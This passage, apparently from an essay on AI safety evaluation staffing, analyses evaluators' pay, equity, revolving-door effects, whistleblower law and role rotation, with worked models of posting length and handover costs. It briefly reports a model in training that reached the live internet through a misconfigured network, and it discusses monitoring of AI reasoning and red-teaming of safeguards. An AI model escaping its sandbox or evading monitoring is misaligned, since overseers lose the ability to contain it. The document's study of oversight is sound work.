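The most a cyber red-teamer can earn is $60,000 less than the minimum for the post that combines safety training with evaluations. That gap might encourage red-teamers to move closer to training, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI values testing less, because the higher-paid post may require more experience. The cybersecurity risks post suggests that a cyber specialist can reach the top salary range in the table without changing subject.

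These are all safety posts at one company, so they don't show whether people who train models outside safety earn more. The pretraining safety post is the closest to ordinary model training, and it has the same pay range as the risk mitigations post.

The effect of a performance bonus depends on what OpenAI counts as performance. If managers mainly reward the number of tests completed, the bonus could lead staff to investigate less, as in the 40-hour example. If managers read the work closely and use their judgement, the bonus may do little harm.

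The effect of equity on evaluators' judgement is also a matter of inference. Suppose an evaluator holds shares worth $1 million, and delaying a model would reduce the company's value by 1%, costing her $10,000. Releasing the model now risks an accident that would halve the company's value and cost her $500,000. Purely as a shareholder, she should prefer the release unless the chance of an accident is above 2%, which is a very high risk to accept if the accident could kill people.

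Shares can make employees cautious about accidents that would ruin the company, but give them no financial reason to prevent harm that falls only on other people. A junior evaluator rarely decides whether to release a model, so her hopes of promotion probably affect her work more than her shares do. The head of Preparedness and members of the Safety Advisory Group have more influence over releases, so their equity is a bigger concern.

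### What a developer could change

The easiest reform is to stop tying evaluators' bonuses to launch dates. The rule should also cover their managers, because a head of evaluation who earns more when a model launches on time can pressure everyone on the team. This rule would not remove the effect of equity. A developer could offer evaluators more salary and fewer shares, but if the share price then tripled, they would have earned much less than the engineers, and some would probably ask to move into engineering.

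A dual ladder is a promotion system in which technical experts can rise in rank and pay without becoming managers. A virologist would no longer have to give up testing models to reach the same grade as a director. The senior technical grades need some authority, such as the right to insist that a weak test be repeated before a release, or colleagues will see them as inferior to management posts. A developer with only four virologists can't have a separate ladder for virology and would need common grades for all its evaluators.

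A dual ladder doesn't change who decides on promotions, so if research managers control the senior grades, evaluators still have to please them. A panel from outside the product line could decide instead, perhaps with an evaluator from another domain, a security engineer and an outside scientist. The panel might read three of the candidate's evaluations closely, including at least one in which she found nothing, and ask what she checked.

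Panel reviews take time, and outside members may overlook useful work, such as a month spent persuading engineers to fix a broken log. The internal members would probably own company shares too. Still, an evaluator would be safer with a panel of three judging her work than with one manager whose launch she had delayed.

A developer could also give evaluators credit when someone later confirms a problem they found. This would make some of their preventive work visible, but it could repeat the mistake of paying for tests. An evaluator might look for minor flaws that are easy to reproduce and neglect much harder questions, such as whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. She would also get no credit for a thorough investigation that correctly cleared a model. The developer should therefore give more credit for serious findings, and some credit for clearing a model if a colleague repeats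 the test and gets the same result.

Evaluators could write down how confident they are before the colleague starts. An evaluator who is regularly 90% sure and wrong half the time should lose credit, but one who reports a 20% chance of a serious problem should not be penalized when it turns out to be nothing, since that should happen four times out of five.

Confirming a finding may take a year or more, and the evaluator could be on another team by then, so she has to receive credit for it even after she moves. This credit is better suited to promotion than to an annual bonus, because a promotion panel can consider several years of findings together and recognise a difficult investigation that a formula would score as zero.

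## How do exit options change what evaluators report?

An evaluator who can't get promoted may look for a job elsewhere, and the hope of getting one can affect her reports long before she leaves. Suppose a biologist at an outside testing organisation would like to work for OpenAI, whose models she tests. She might describe a worrying result mildly to avoid annoying the people who could hire her. Or she might track down a flaw that OpenAI's own staff had missed, to show them her skill.

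Economists study both possibilities as the "revolving door", the movement of staff between overseers and the firms they oversee. The prospect of a job at one of these firms encourages leniency if firms hire overseers in return for favours or for their contacts, but hard work and sometimes severity if firms mainly want expertise. Studies of American patent examiners, credit-rating analysts and government lawyers have found evidence of both effects.

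### Patent examiners

Examiners at the US patent office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners (*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, 2018). Within each narrow technical field, the office assigns applications almost at random, so an examiner can't favour a firm by picking its easiest ones.

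Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. They also seem to have been lenient towards firms they might have joined. Job-seekers care a great deal about location, and these examiners' grant rates were 6.2–11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. The extra patents were probably weaker, since the patents they granted to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents.

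Examiners were most lenient toward the firms they later joined in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. Admiration for a firm's work would not easily explain either pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that examiners and firms need not have made a deal, because an unspoken understanding would have the same effect.

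Supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions but were usually too busy to check them properly, so the result applies best to AI evaluators whose work nobody repeats.

### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but there was no evidence that they did so for the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

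Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, looked at analysts' job prospects more broadly and found that more accurate analysts had better prospects. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's who worked on 24,406 ratings of securitised products, such as bundles of mortgages, between 2000 and 2009. About 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold products Moody's rated. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to the ratings.

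An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78% more likely to join one of these banks. The banks might have picked the most skilled analysts, who would have been accurate anyway. Kempf therefore looked for times when an analyst's chance of a bank job changed, for instance because banks were recruiting more. A rise of one standard deviation in that chance improved accuracy by 38–44%.

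In an earlier draft, Kempf (2017) set out the incentive in a small model. The analyst works harder until:

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔU

C′(e) is the cost to her of a little more effort, p′(e) is how much that effort raises her chance of a bank job, and ΔU is what she would gain from the job. To use invented numbers, suppose the job is worth an extra $600,000 to her over her career, and a month of checking mortgage records would raise her chance of an offer from 7% to 9%. The month's work is then worth $12,000 to her. Someone who is almost sure to get an offer, or almost sure not to, has less reason to make the effort.

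Banks also rewarded favours. An analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deal was more likely to end up at that bank, although optimistic ratings didn't improve analysts' prospects overall. If a generous rating raised her chance there by one percentage point, but the later correction lowered her combined chance at the other banks by two, she would lose $6,000 by being generous. In the draft, Kempf found that analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating, so most of them probably had more to gain from accuracy.

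### Lawyers at the securities regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies that mislead investors, and the law firms that defend those companies often hire its lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% left for private law firms. The researchers measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

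Lawyers who left for firms with a lot of SEC defence work had been tougher while at the SEC. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and a charge against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. Firms that often fight the SEC want lawyers who can build a strong case, and winning one is a good way for lawyers to show they can. But on some measures, lawyers were more lenient if they were based in Washington or later joined firms with many former SEC staff, perhaps because contacts were more valuable there.

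The study covers only cases that the SEC brought. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could have dropped an investigation, and the SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigated but never charged. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this by examining cases with so much press coverage that they would have been hard to drop, and found none. The gap is still serious for AI developers, because the easiest favour an evaluator can do is not to test what worries her most, and her reports on everything else could still be strict.

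Kempf noticed that studies of an overseer's dealings with the firm that later hired him tend to find leniency, while studies of his job prospects in general tend to find benefits. Both can be true of the same person. The balance may also vary between workplaces, and *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that it does among US government agencies.

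### Who might hire an AI evaluator?

If Kempf is right, it matters where an evaluator hopes to go. Someone at OpenAI who would like to join Anthropic wouldn't improve her chances by going easy on OpenAI's models, because Anthropic would want her for her skill. She is like a credit rating analyst hoping to join a bank whose securities she doesn't rate. Dylan Scandinaro made this kind of move, from Anthropic to OpenAI. Obsolete reported that John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved the following February to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, another of OpenAI's safety leaders, also joined Thinking Machines.

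Rival developers may still be wary of someone who has publicly criticised her last employer. The job market among developers could therefore reward careful private work more than open dissent.

An assessor at METR or Apollo Research who hopes to join OpenAI is in a position much closer to the patent examiner's. In 2025 Tomek Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo, and both later worked at OpenAI. These two moves don't show whether hopes of a job affect what evaluators report. Tabakovic and Wollmann's method could be used to test this if outside organisations kept enough records to compare each evaluator's findings about future employers with their findings about other developers.

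### Narrow skills and few buyers

Overseers with a narrow specialism may have few other possible employers. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites research finding that 15 of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010 later worked for or advised the drug industry. In the invented example above, the generous rating was a poor career move because the analyst had many other banks to impress. It might have helped the analyst's career if there had been only one other possible employer.

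A specialist's exit options depend more on how many employers want the skill than on how narrow the subject is. A cybersecurity specialist can work for a bank, a government or almost any software company. A virologist could go to a university or a drug company, though she would probably have less use there for what she had learned about testing AI. An interpretability researcher can choose mainly from AI developers and a few research groups, so she has the most to lose by offending them.

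Broad skills can make an evaluator more independent. An evaluation engineer who can write software could fall out with every AI developer and still earn a good living elsewhere. But a generalist valued mainly for knowing how one company's teams fit together would find that knowledge worth little outside the company. Scarcity also protects some specialists, since a developer with only four virologists has a strong reason not to lose one in an argument over a report.

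### Leaving or arguing

People can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving or by complaining, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, so the railways no longer had to listen to them.

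An evaluator with a good outside offer risks less by quitting or by speaking up. Suppose she earns $400,000 and thinks there is a 20% chance she would lose her job if she opposed a release. If she lost it without another offer, she would expect to be out of work for a year.

| Expected cost to her over a year | No other offer | Offer of $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing the release | $80,000 | $10,000 |
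| Leaving now | $400,000 | $50,000 |

With the offer, she risks little by arguing, so she can be blunt. But leaving would now cost her only $50,000, and if she expects to lose the argument, she may prefer to leave without having it. The company would then lose someone willing to object, while colleagues without offers would stay and keep quiet.

An evaluator's threat to leave can also give her argument more weight, particularly if the company would struggle to replace her, but she can use it only while she is still there. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time before he resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had come second to products. A public resignation like his, or like David Robinson's, reaches far more people than an internal memo, but someone who has left can't see the next set of test results.

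Hirschman also observed that some exits are incomplete, because people who leave an organization can still be affected by what it does. Someone who leaves an arms manufacturer, for example, still lives in a world with its weapons. An evaluator who resigns because she fears a catastrophe is likewise no safer from it afterwards, which gives her a reason to stay and argue for longer than her career interests alone would justify.

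### OpenAI's exit agreements and unvested shares

AI developers pay staff partly in equity, which normally "vests", or becomes theirs, in stages. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back equity that had already vested. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that month that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. If they refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, they could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

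Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days of Piper's report, the company said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. It also said it would not cancel vested equity. In October 2024 it published a policy on how staff could raise concerns, internally or with government agencies. Former employees still have to keep trade secrets, so they can say they think a model is dangerous but may not be able to publish the test result that convinced them.

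While the old agreements discouraged people from speaking after they left, ordinary vesting discourages them from leaving. It can also discourage an employee from arguing, because she normally loses her unvested shares if the company dismisses her.

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026 (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). He had worked there for four months, and equity started to vest only after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what the pressure to win might lead to.

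Coxon would have had Anthropic shares if he had waited two more months, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting them. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, but he criticised both companies. His case is weak evidence about evaluators, because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He also gave up four months' progress towards a grant, and someone three years into a larger one might have stayed.

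A developer can make leaving less costly by letting shares vest sooner and more often. OpenAI dropped its six-month vesting wait for new employees in December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Smaller, more frequent instalments also avoid creating a single date before which speaking up is especially expensive.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So an employee could endorse the warning without resigning. But Hubinger is senior and well known, and a junior evaluator would want to know whether someone at her own level had done the same and later been promoted.

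### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

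Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it never explained what he had said wrong. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

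Balesni said that OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and that the researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He thinks OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

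Both sides could be partly right, because a person can raise unwelcome concerns and also mishandle a document. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge without knowing what information was involved. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. If Korbak's account is accurate, his successor knows that talking to METR can lead to someone losing the job, but not which remarks carry that risk. The sensible response would be to say as little as possible. METR had to ask for missing data during the Hugging Face investigation, and a more cautious contact might have helped less.

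OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without discussing the three researchers. It could give staff written examples of what they may tell an outside evaluator, and name someone to answer questions about unclear cases the same day. Employees who followed that advice would have a record to show if anyone accused them of a breach.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most evaluators and oversight staff. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects them when they report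 violations of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer ignoring its published safety framework. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

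The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to METR or newspapers. If SB 53 applied to a researcher in Korbak's position, his warnings to his managers might be protected, provided he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic risk, but his conversations with METR would not be.

Many disagreements about evaluation would also fall outside SB 53. If a manager cuts a biology test from ten days to four, an evaluator may be right that the test is now too weak, but the cut may not break the company's framework or create a specific danger she can identify. The law also covers only employees, not contractors or embedded evaluators, and a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected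 breach of the law to a manager or the government, but a company can race recklessly without breaking the law.

The European Union goes further in protecting people who go public. Its whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, can cover them if official channels have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The law gives little help to an evaluator whose manager stops inviting her to meetings. She would struggle to prove why it happened, and the AI model she was worried about could be retired before a court case ended. An outside job offer is often better protection because she can use it the same week.

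### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars someone from certain jobs or tasks for a time after leaving an oversight post. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of its clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. A rule like this stops a former official from using friendships at the agency right after he leaves. It does little to prevent leniency while he is still in the post, because he can still take the job afterward.

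Barring the job itself would reduce the temptation but could put people off becoming evaluators. Suppose an evaluator at a nonprofit earns $180,000 and could earn $310,000 at OpenAI, the lowest salary it advertised for a Preparedness researcher. A one-year bar would cost her $130,000 before equity if she stayed at the nonprofit. A young engineer who saw testing as a way into the industry might go straight to a developer instead. Tabakovic and Wollmann make a similar point about patent examiners and warn against treating their results as a case for cooling-off periods. A bar could also weaken the incentive Kempf found among analysts to do good work.

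It would be hardest on people with few possible employers, such as interpretability researchers, so it could deter some of the evaluators who are hardest to replace.

Kempf suggests that a ban on joining only the firms an analyst has recently rated would do less damage than a broad one. With so few AI developers, the two bans might not differ much for evaluators. An evaluator who had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the past year would lose three of the employers most likely to want her.

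Developers in California would also have trouble imposing such a rule by contract, because the state won't enforce most agreements that restrict where people can work. American audit law restricts the accounting firm instead. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The auditor can still take the job, but the company then has to find another accounting firm. A similar rule for AI evaluators could backfire, since a developer could get rid of a tough evaluation organization for a year by hiring the head of its team.

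The rules for credit-rating agencies offer a milder alternative. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires an agency to disclose when one of its analysts joins a company the analyst helped to rate, and to review the earlier ratings. An AI testing organisation could do the same when one of its evaluators joins a developer she has assessed. A colleague would repeat a few of her recent tests and review the suspicions she had recorded as harmless. This would take perhaps two weeks and bar nobody from a job, but it would miss any suspicion she never wrote down.

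## Which roles should rotate, and which should not?

How long someone should stay in a role depends mainly on how long they take to become good at it and how quickly familiarity erodes their independence. A small mathematical model can show how these two factors trade off. Its values are invented, so a developer can't use it to choose a number of months, but it can show which facts would change the answer.

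### How long should a posting last?

Suppose an evaluator begins a posting with no relevant skill and full independence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. After t months:

skill = 1 − e^(−t/a)

independence = e^(−t/k)

She learns faster when a is smaller and loses independence more slowly when k is larger. If a = 6 and k = 60, she reaches 63% of full skill after six months and 86% after a year. Her independence falls to 82% after one year and 37% after five.

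Assume that the value of her work at any moment is her skill multiplied by her independence. The average over a posting of T months is then:

average = [k(1 − e^(−T/k)) − m(1 − e^(−T/m))] / T, where m = ak / (a + k)

For a posting of 30 months, m is 5.45, the first term in the square brackets is 23.61 and the second is 5.43. The average is therefore 18.18 / 30, or 0.61.

| Months in post | New subject (a = 6, k = 60) | Same subject, new assignment (a = 2, k = 60) | New subject, with checks on her work (a = 6, k = 120) |
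|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 18 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

If each move takes her to a new subject, the best posting lasts about 30 months, but anything from two to three years is nearly as good. If she keeps her subject and changes only what she examines, she relearns faster, and her average peaks at 0.76 with postings of about 17 months. If regular checks by colleagues halve the rate at which she loses independence, as in the last column, she could stay for five years and average 0.69, which is higher than the average for any posting length in the first column.

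The most doubtful assumption is that a move fully restores independence. An evaluator who changes teams inside one company still has the same employer, the same shares and many of the same friends. If each move restored only half of the independence she had lost, the best long-run average for the first column would drop from 0.61 to 0.46, achieved with postings of about 20 months. If moves restored none of it, they would only reduce skill.

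Six months is also an optimistic estimate of how long it takes to learn a subject. With a = 24, which may be more accurate for a biologist learning cybersecurity, the best posting lasts nearly five years and the average is only 0.36. But the first column understates how well people perform when their testing methods carry over to the new subject.

### How many people leave anyway?

The calculation also assumes that nobody quits. If four people leave a team of twelve each year, the mean stay is 12 / 4, or three years, even without a rotation rule. If they leave at a steady rate, only about 43% of recruits will still be there after 30 months, so most would leave before a 30-month rotation rule applied to them.

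Turnover at the large developers seems to be lower than that. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, put retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) reports that these figures are the share of recruits still employed at the end of their second year. At a steady rate, OpenAI's 67% means that about 18% of its staff leave each year and that the average stay is about five years.

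The same calculation gives a mean stay of nine years at Anthropic, which is longer than the company has existed, so these rates are unreliable when projected far ahead. They also cover all staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo's rough count suggests that OpenAI's safety staff have at times left faster. David Robinson's remark that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees is weaker evidence of high turnover than it sounds, because at a company that doubled its staff every year and lost nobody, only about 9% of employees would have been there that long.

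Suppose that each vacancy lasts four months and that the team then loses the equivalent of six months of fully skilled work while the recruit learns, as in the first column of the table. With four departures a year, the team would lose 40 of its 144 person-months, or 28% of its capacity. Rotating three specialists to new assignments each year would take about six person-months, while halving the departures would save 20.

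Retention is therefore the more urgent problem for a developer that loses a third of its evaluators each year. At a rate closer to 10%, enough people stay for a long time that familiarity becomes a concern. But even frequent departures are a poor substitute for rotation. The person who has spent seven years with the same engineers may be the one who stays, so a team with high turnover still needs someone to check its veterans' work.

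A rotation rule would do little about the usual reasons people leave. Google DeepMind lost Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, and several other prominent researchers in August 2026. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that people had recently left because of rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Most of those who left were not evaluators, but the same rivals also hire evaluators. Compulsory rotation could make departures more likely, because a virologist moved off virology has one more reason to accept a rival's offer.

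### Six roles

The considerations favour different arrangements for different jobs.

| Role | What should stay the same | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain evaluator | Subject | Model family or product, every 18 months to two years |
| Red-teamer | Main method of attack | Target, every few months |
| Test engineer | Testing method | Risk domain, about every two years |
| Monitoring staff | Permanent leads | Systems watched, and some of the staff |
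| Team head | Post, for four or five years | Holder, on a planned date |
| Release adviser | Two-year term | Half of the group each year |

Domain evaluators lose the most expertise when they change subject, because their judgement takes years to acquire. Giving them a new assignment in the same subject may achieve little at a developer with one main model family, because they would still be judging the same colleagues' work. Such a developer should leave them in place and have someone else repeat a sample of their evaluations.

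Specialists can also get a fresh view by changing employers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes the careers of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers who wrote it and whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, and Wang had interned at OpenAI and led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI. The three had worked together on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning before they joined OpenAI, where two of them continued that work. A developer that keeps in touch with former evaluators can rehire people who have seen how others do the job.

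Red-teamers should change targets more often, because someone who has attacked the same safeguard for a year tends to try variations on what worked before. Short stints by staff from other teams also suit this job, as they suited the CIA's Red Cell. But the hardest attacks may take months of work on one target, and a red-teamer with a fixed moving date might give up on a promising attack. The date should therefore be a default, and a red-teamer who can show a colleague partial progress should be able to stay until the attack works or clearly fails.

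Test engineers are the best candidates for domain rotation because much of their method carries over from one domain to another. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which may involve human experts. An engineer who moved to a new domain could be useful on the automated tests from the first week, while specialists handled the deep dives.

But every test has quirks that only its builder knows, and that knowledge may be lost when the builder leaves. Even a small change to a test can matter, as when the update to Anthropic's virology exam reversed the ranking of two models. The new engineer should first run the old test on a saved model and try to reproduce the old score. If the scores don't match, the two engineers can find out why while the first one still remembers the details.

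Monitoring staff need to be available at all hours. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfigured network. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, since an employee who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year averages 34 hours a week over the full year.

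Many developers will have to borrow some of those people from security or infrastructure. Like the product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, they already know the systems, so functional rotation works better here than in biology. But an engineer on loan from model training may hesitate to stop a run that belongs to the team he will rejoin. The duty roster should keep him off that team's runs, and a written rule should list the alerts that require him to stop a run before discussing it. A permanent lead can decide cases the rule doesn't cover.

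Team heads should stay longer than OpenAI's heads of Preparedness did. Johannes Heidecke's work as OpenAI's head of safety systems covered model alignment, reward systems and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web, and five months is too short to learn all of it. A head who stays for five years may come to share the research leaders' view of what counts as an acceptable risk, and so may her whole team. An outside review in her third year would protect against this better than replacing her in her first. She should also know her leaving date well in advance, so that her successor can start before she goes.

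The case for fixed terms is strongest for release advisers, because they weigh evidence that other people produce and depend less on deep knowledge of one subject. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets one-year terms for every member of the Safety Advisory Group, including its leader. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and may reappoint them. These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

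Short renewable terms give executives a chance every year to drop an adviser who has been awkward, so advisers who want another term have some reason to be agreeable. A single two-year term, with half of the group leaving each year, would remove that incentive and still leave people who remember the last difficult release. The company would lose some good advisers early, but it could ask them to brief their successors and let them serve again after a gap. If few qualified people are available, it might have to accept a second term. A board committee should then make the reappointment, rather than the executives whose plans the adviser reviews.

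### A team of twelve

Suppose a developer has two model families and a team of twelve people who evaluate and red-team them. The team covers the three areas OpenAI's framework tracks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A separate group handles monitoring.

| Post | People | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | 6, two in each area | Each pair swaps model families every two years, with one pair swapping every eight months |
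| Test engineers | 2 | Each moves to another area every two years, a year apart |
| Staff from other functions | 2 | Two-year terms, one ending each year |
| Coordinator, who reads the area reports together | 1 | Four years |
| Head | 1 | Four years, with the handover two years after the coordinator's |

The specialists could stay for decades if they wanted to, with promotion on a dual ladder, which lets them advance without becoming managers. Two people in each area give the team cover for illness and resignations, and each can tell when the other's conclusion looks wrong.

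The staff from other functions might be a product security engineer and a researcher from model training. Given the research on temporary internal auditors, the developer should fill only two of the twelve posts this way and put neither person in charge. Neither should test anything they helped build or anything that belongs to the team they will rejoin. The head of evaluation, rather than their old manager, should write their performance reviews.

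People will also leave at times that don't fit the schedule. At the turnover rate implied by OpenAI's retention figure, the team would lose about two people a year. When a specialist resigns, the head should postpone that pair's next swap, because the area already has one newcomer and needs the other specialist to stay.

### Designing the handover

During a handover, a successor who reads the old verdict first will probably find reasons to agree with it, so she should reach her own before seeing it. The coordinator should pick one of the departing evaluator's finished evaluations at random, without telling either evaluator beforehand which it will be. The successor receives the test, the saved model and the original transcripts, but not the verdict. She repeats the work and writes down her own verdict and how confident she is in it. The two evaluators compare verdicts only after that, while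 the departing one is still there to explain hers.

They need to allow for chance. If a model has an even chance of success on each of 20 tasks, the number of successes in two runs of the test would differ by four or more about 27% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake. A gap of that size is therefore weak evidence about the first evaluator's work. It would be more worrying if both evaluators read the same transcript and only the successor saw a danger in it. The coordinator should send a disagreement like that to a third person, since both evaluators now have a verdict to defend.

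A successor who works alongside their predecessor may already have heard the verdict. The coordinator can then ask about something narrower that the two are unlikely to have discussed, such as which of 40 transcripts deserve a second look. For the most important evaluations, an outside expert would be better.

After the comparison, the departing evaluator introduces her successor to outside experts and goes through her own unresolved doubts. Then she watches the successor run a live evaluation. If a newcomer learned as fast during a three-month overlap as she would on her own, she would start working alone at 39% of full skill in the calculation above, instead of zero.

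Much of the written record could come from documents that developers may soon produce anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an argument about risk that sets out its claims and the evidence for each. A successor could use one to find which conclusions depend on a test she no longer trusts. But people write safety cases to justify going ahead, so a safety case may omit odd results that someone decided to ignore, and evaluators should log those separately.

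### What it would cost

If everyone works 44 weeks a year, a team of twelve has 528 staff-weeks. The arrangement might use them as follows, again with invented but plausible durations.

| Activity | Calculation | Staff-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap for staff from other functions | 1 handover × 6 weeks | 6 |
| Swaps between model families | 3 people × 2 weeks | 6 |
| Overlap for test engineers | 1 move × 4 weeks | 4 |
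| Overlap for the head or coordinator | 12 weeks every two years | 6 |
| Repeated evaluations | 5 × 2 weeks | 10 |
| Written log | 12 people × 1 hour a week | 13 |
| Total | | 45 |

That is 8.5% of the team's time, or about one full-time person. People also work less well just after a move. If the team loses the equivalent of two months' fully skilled work when someone takes a new assignment or a test engineer changes area, and six months' when someone takes a new job, the yearly loss is about 17 person-months, or 12% of capacity. Some of that loss falls within the handover weeks, when the predecessor is still covering the work, so the two percentages partly overlap and the arrangement would use at most about a fifth of the team's capacity.

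A manager might reasonably prefer to use that time for more evaluations, although the team would then have less of the backup that David Robinson recommended. The time is still less than the team would lose by moving everybody to a new subject every 30 months, which would mean about five moves a year and 29 lost person-months, not counting handovers.

If the team has to cut back, it should drop the swaps between model families before the repeated evaluations. The swaps take six weeks and the repeats take ten, but only the swaps lose the team skill, up to six months' worth. The study of Argentine loan officers also suggests that expecting a successor to check the work provides much of the benefit of rotation. The log takes more time than anything else in the table, but the repeats would be much harder to interpret without it.

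### A team of three

A team with one biologist, one cybersecurity specialist and one test engineer can't rotate anyone between subjects. If the biologist moved to cybersecurity, nobody would be left to judge a virology result. The six months of skill she lost would equal a sixth of the team's working time for the year.

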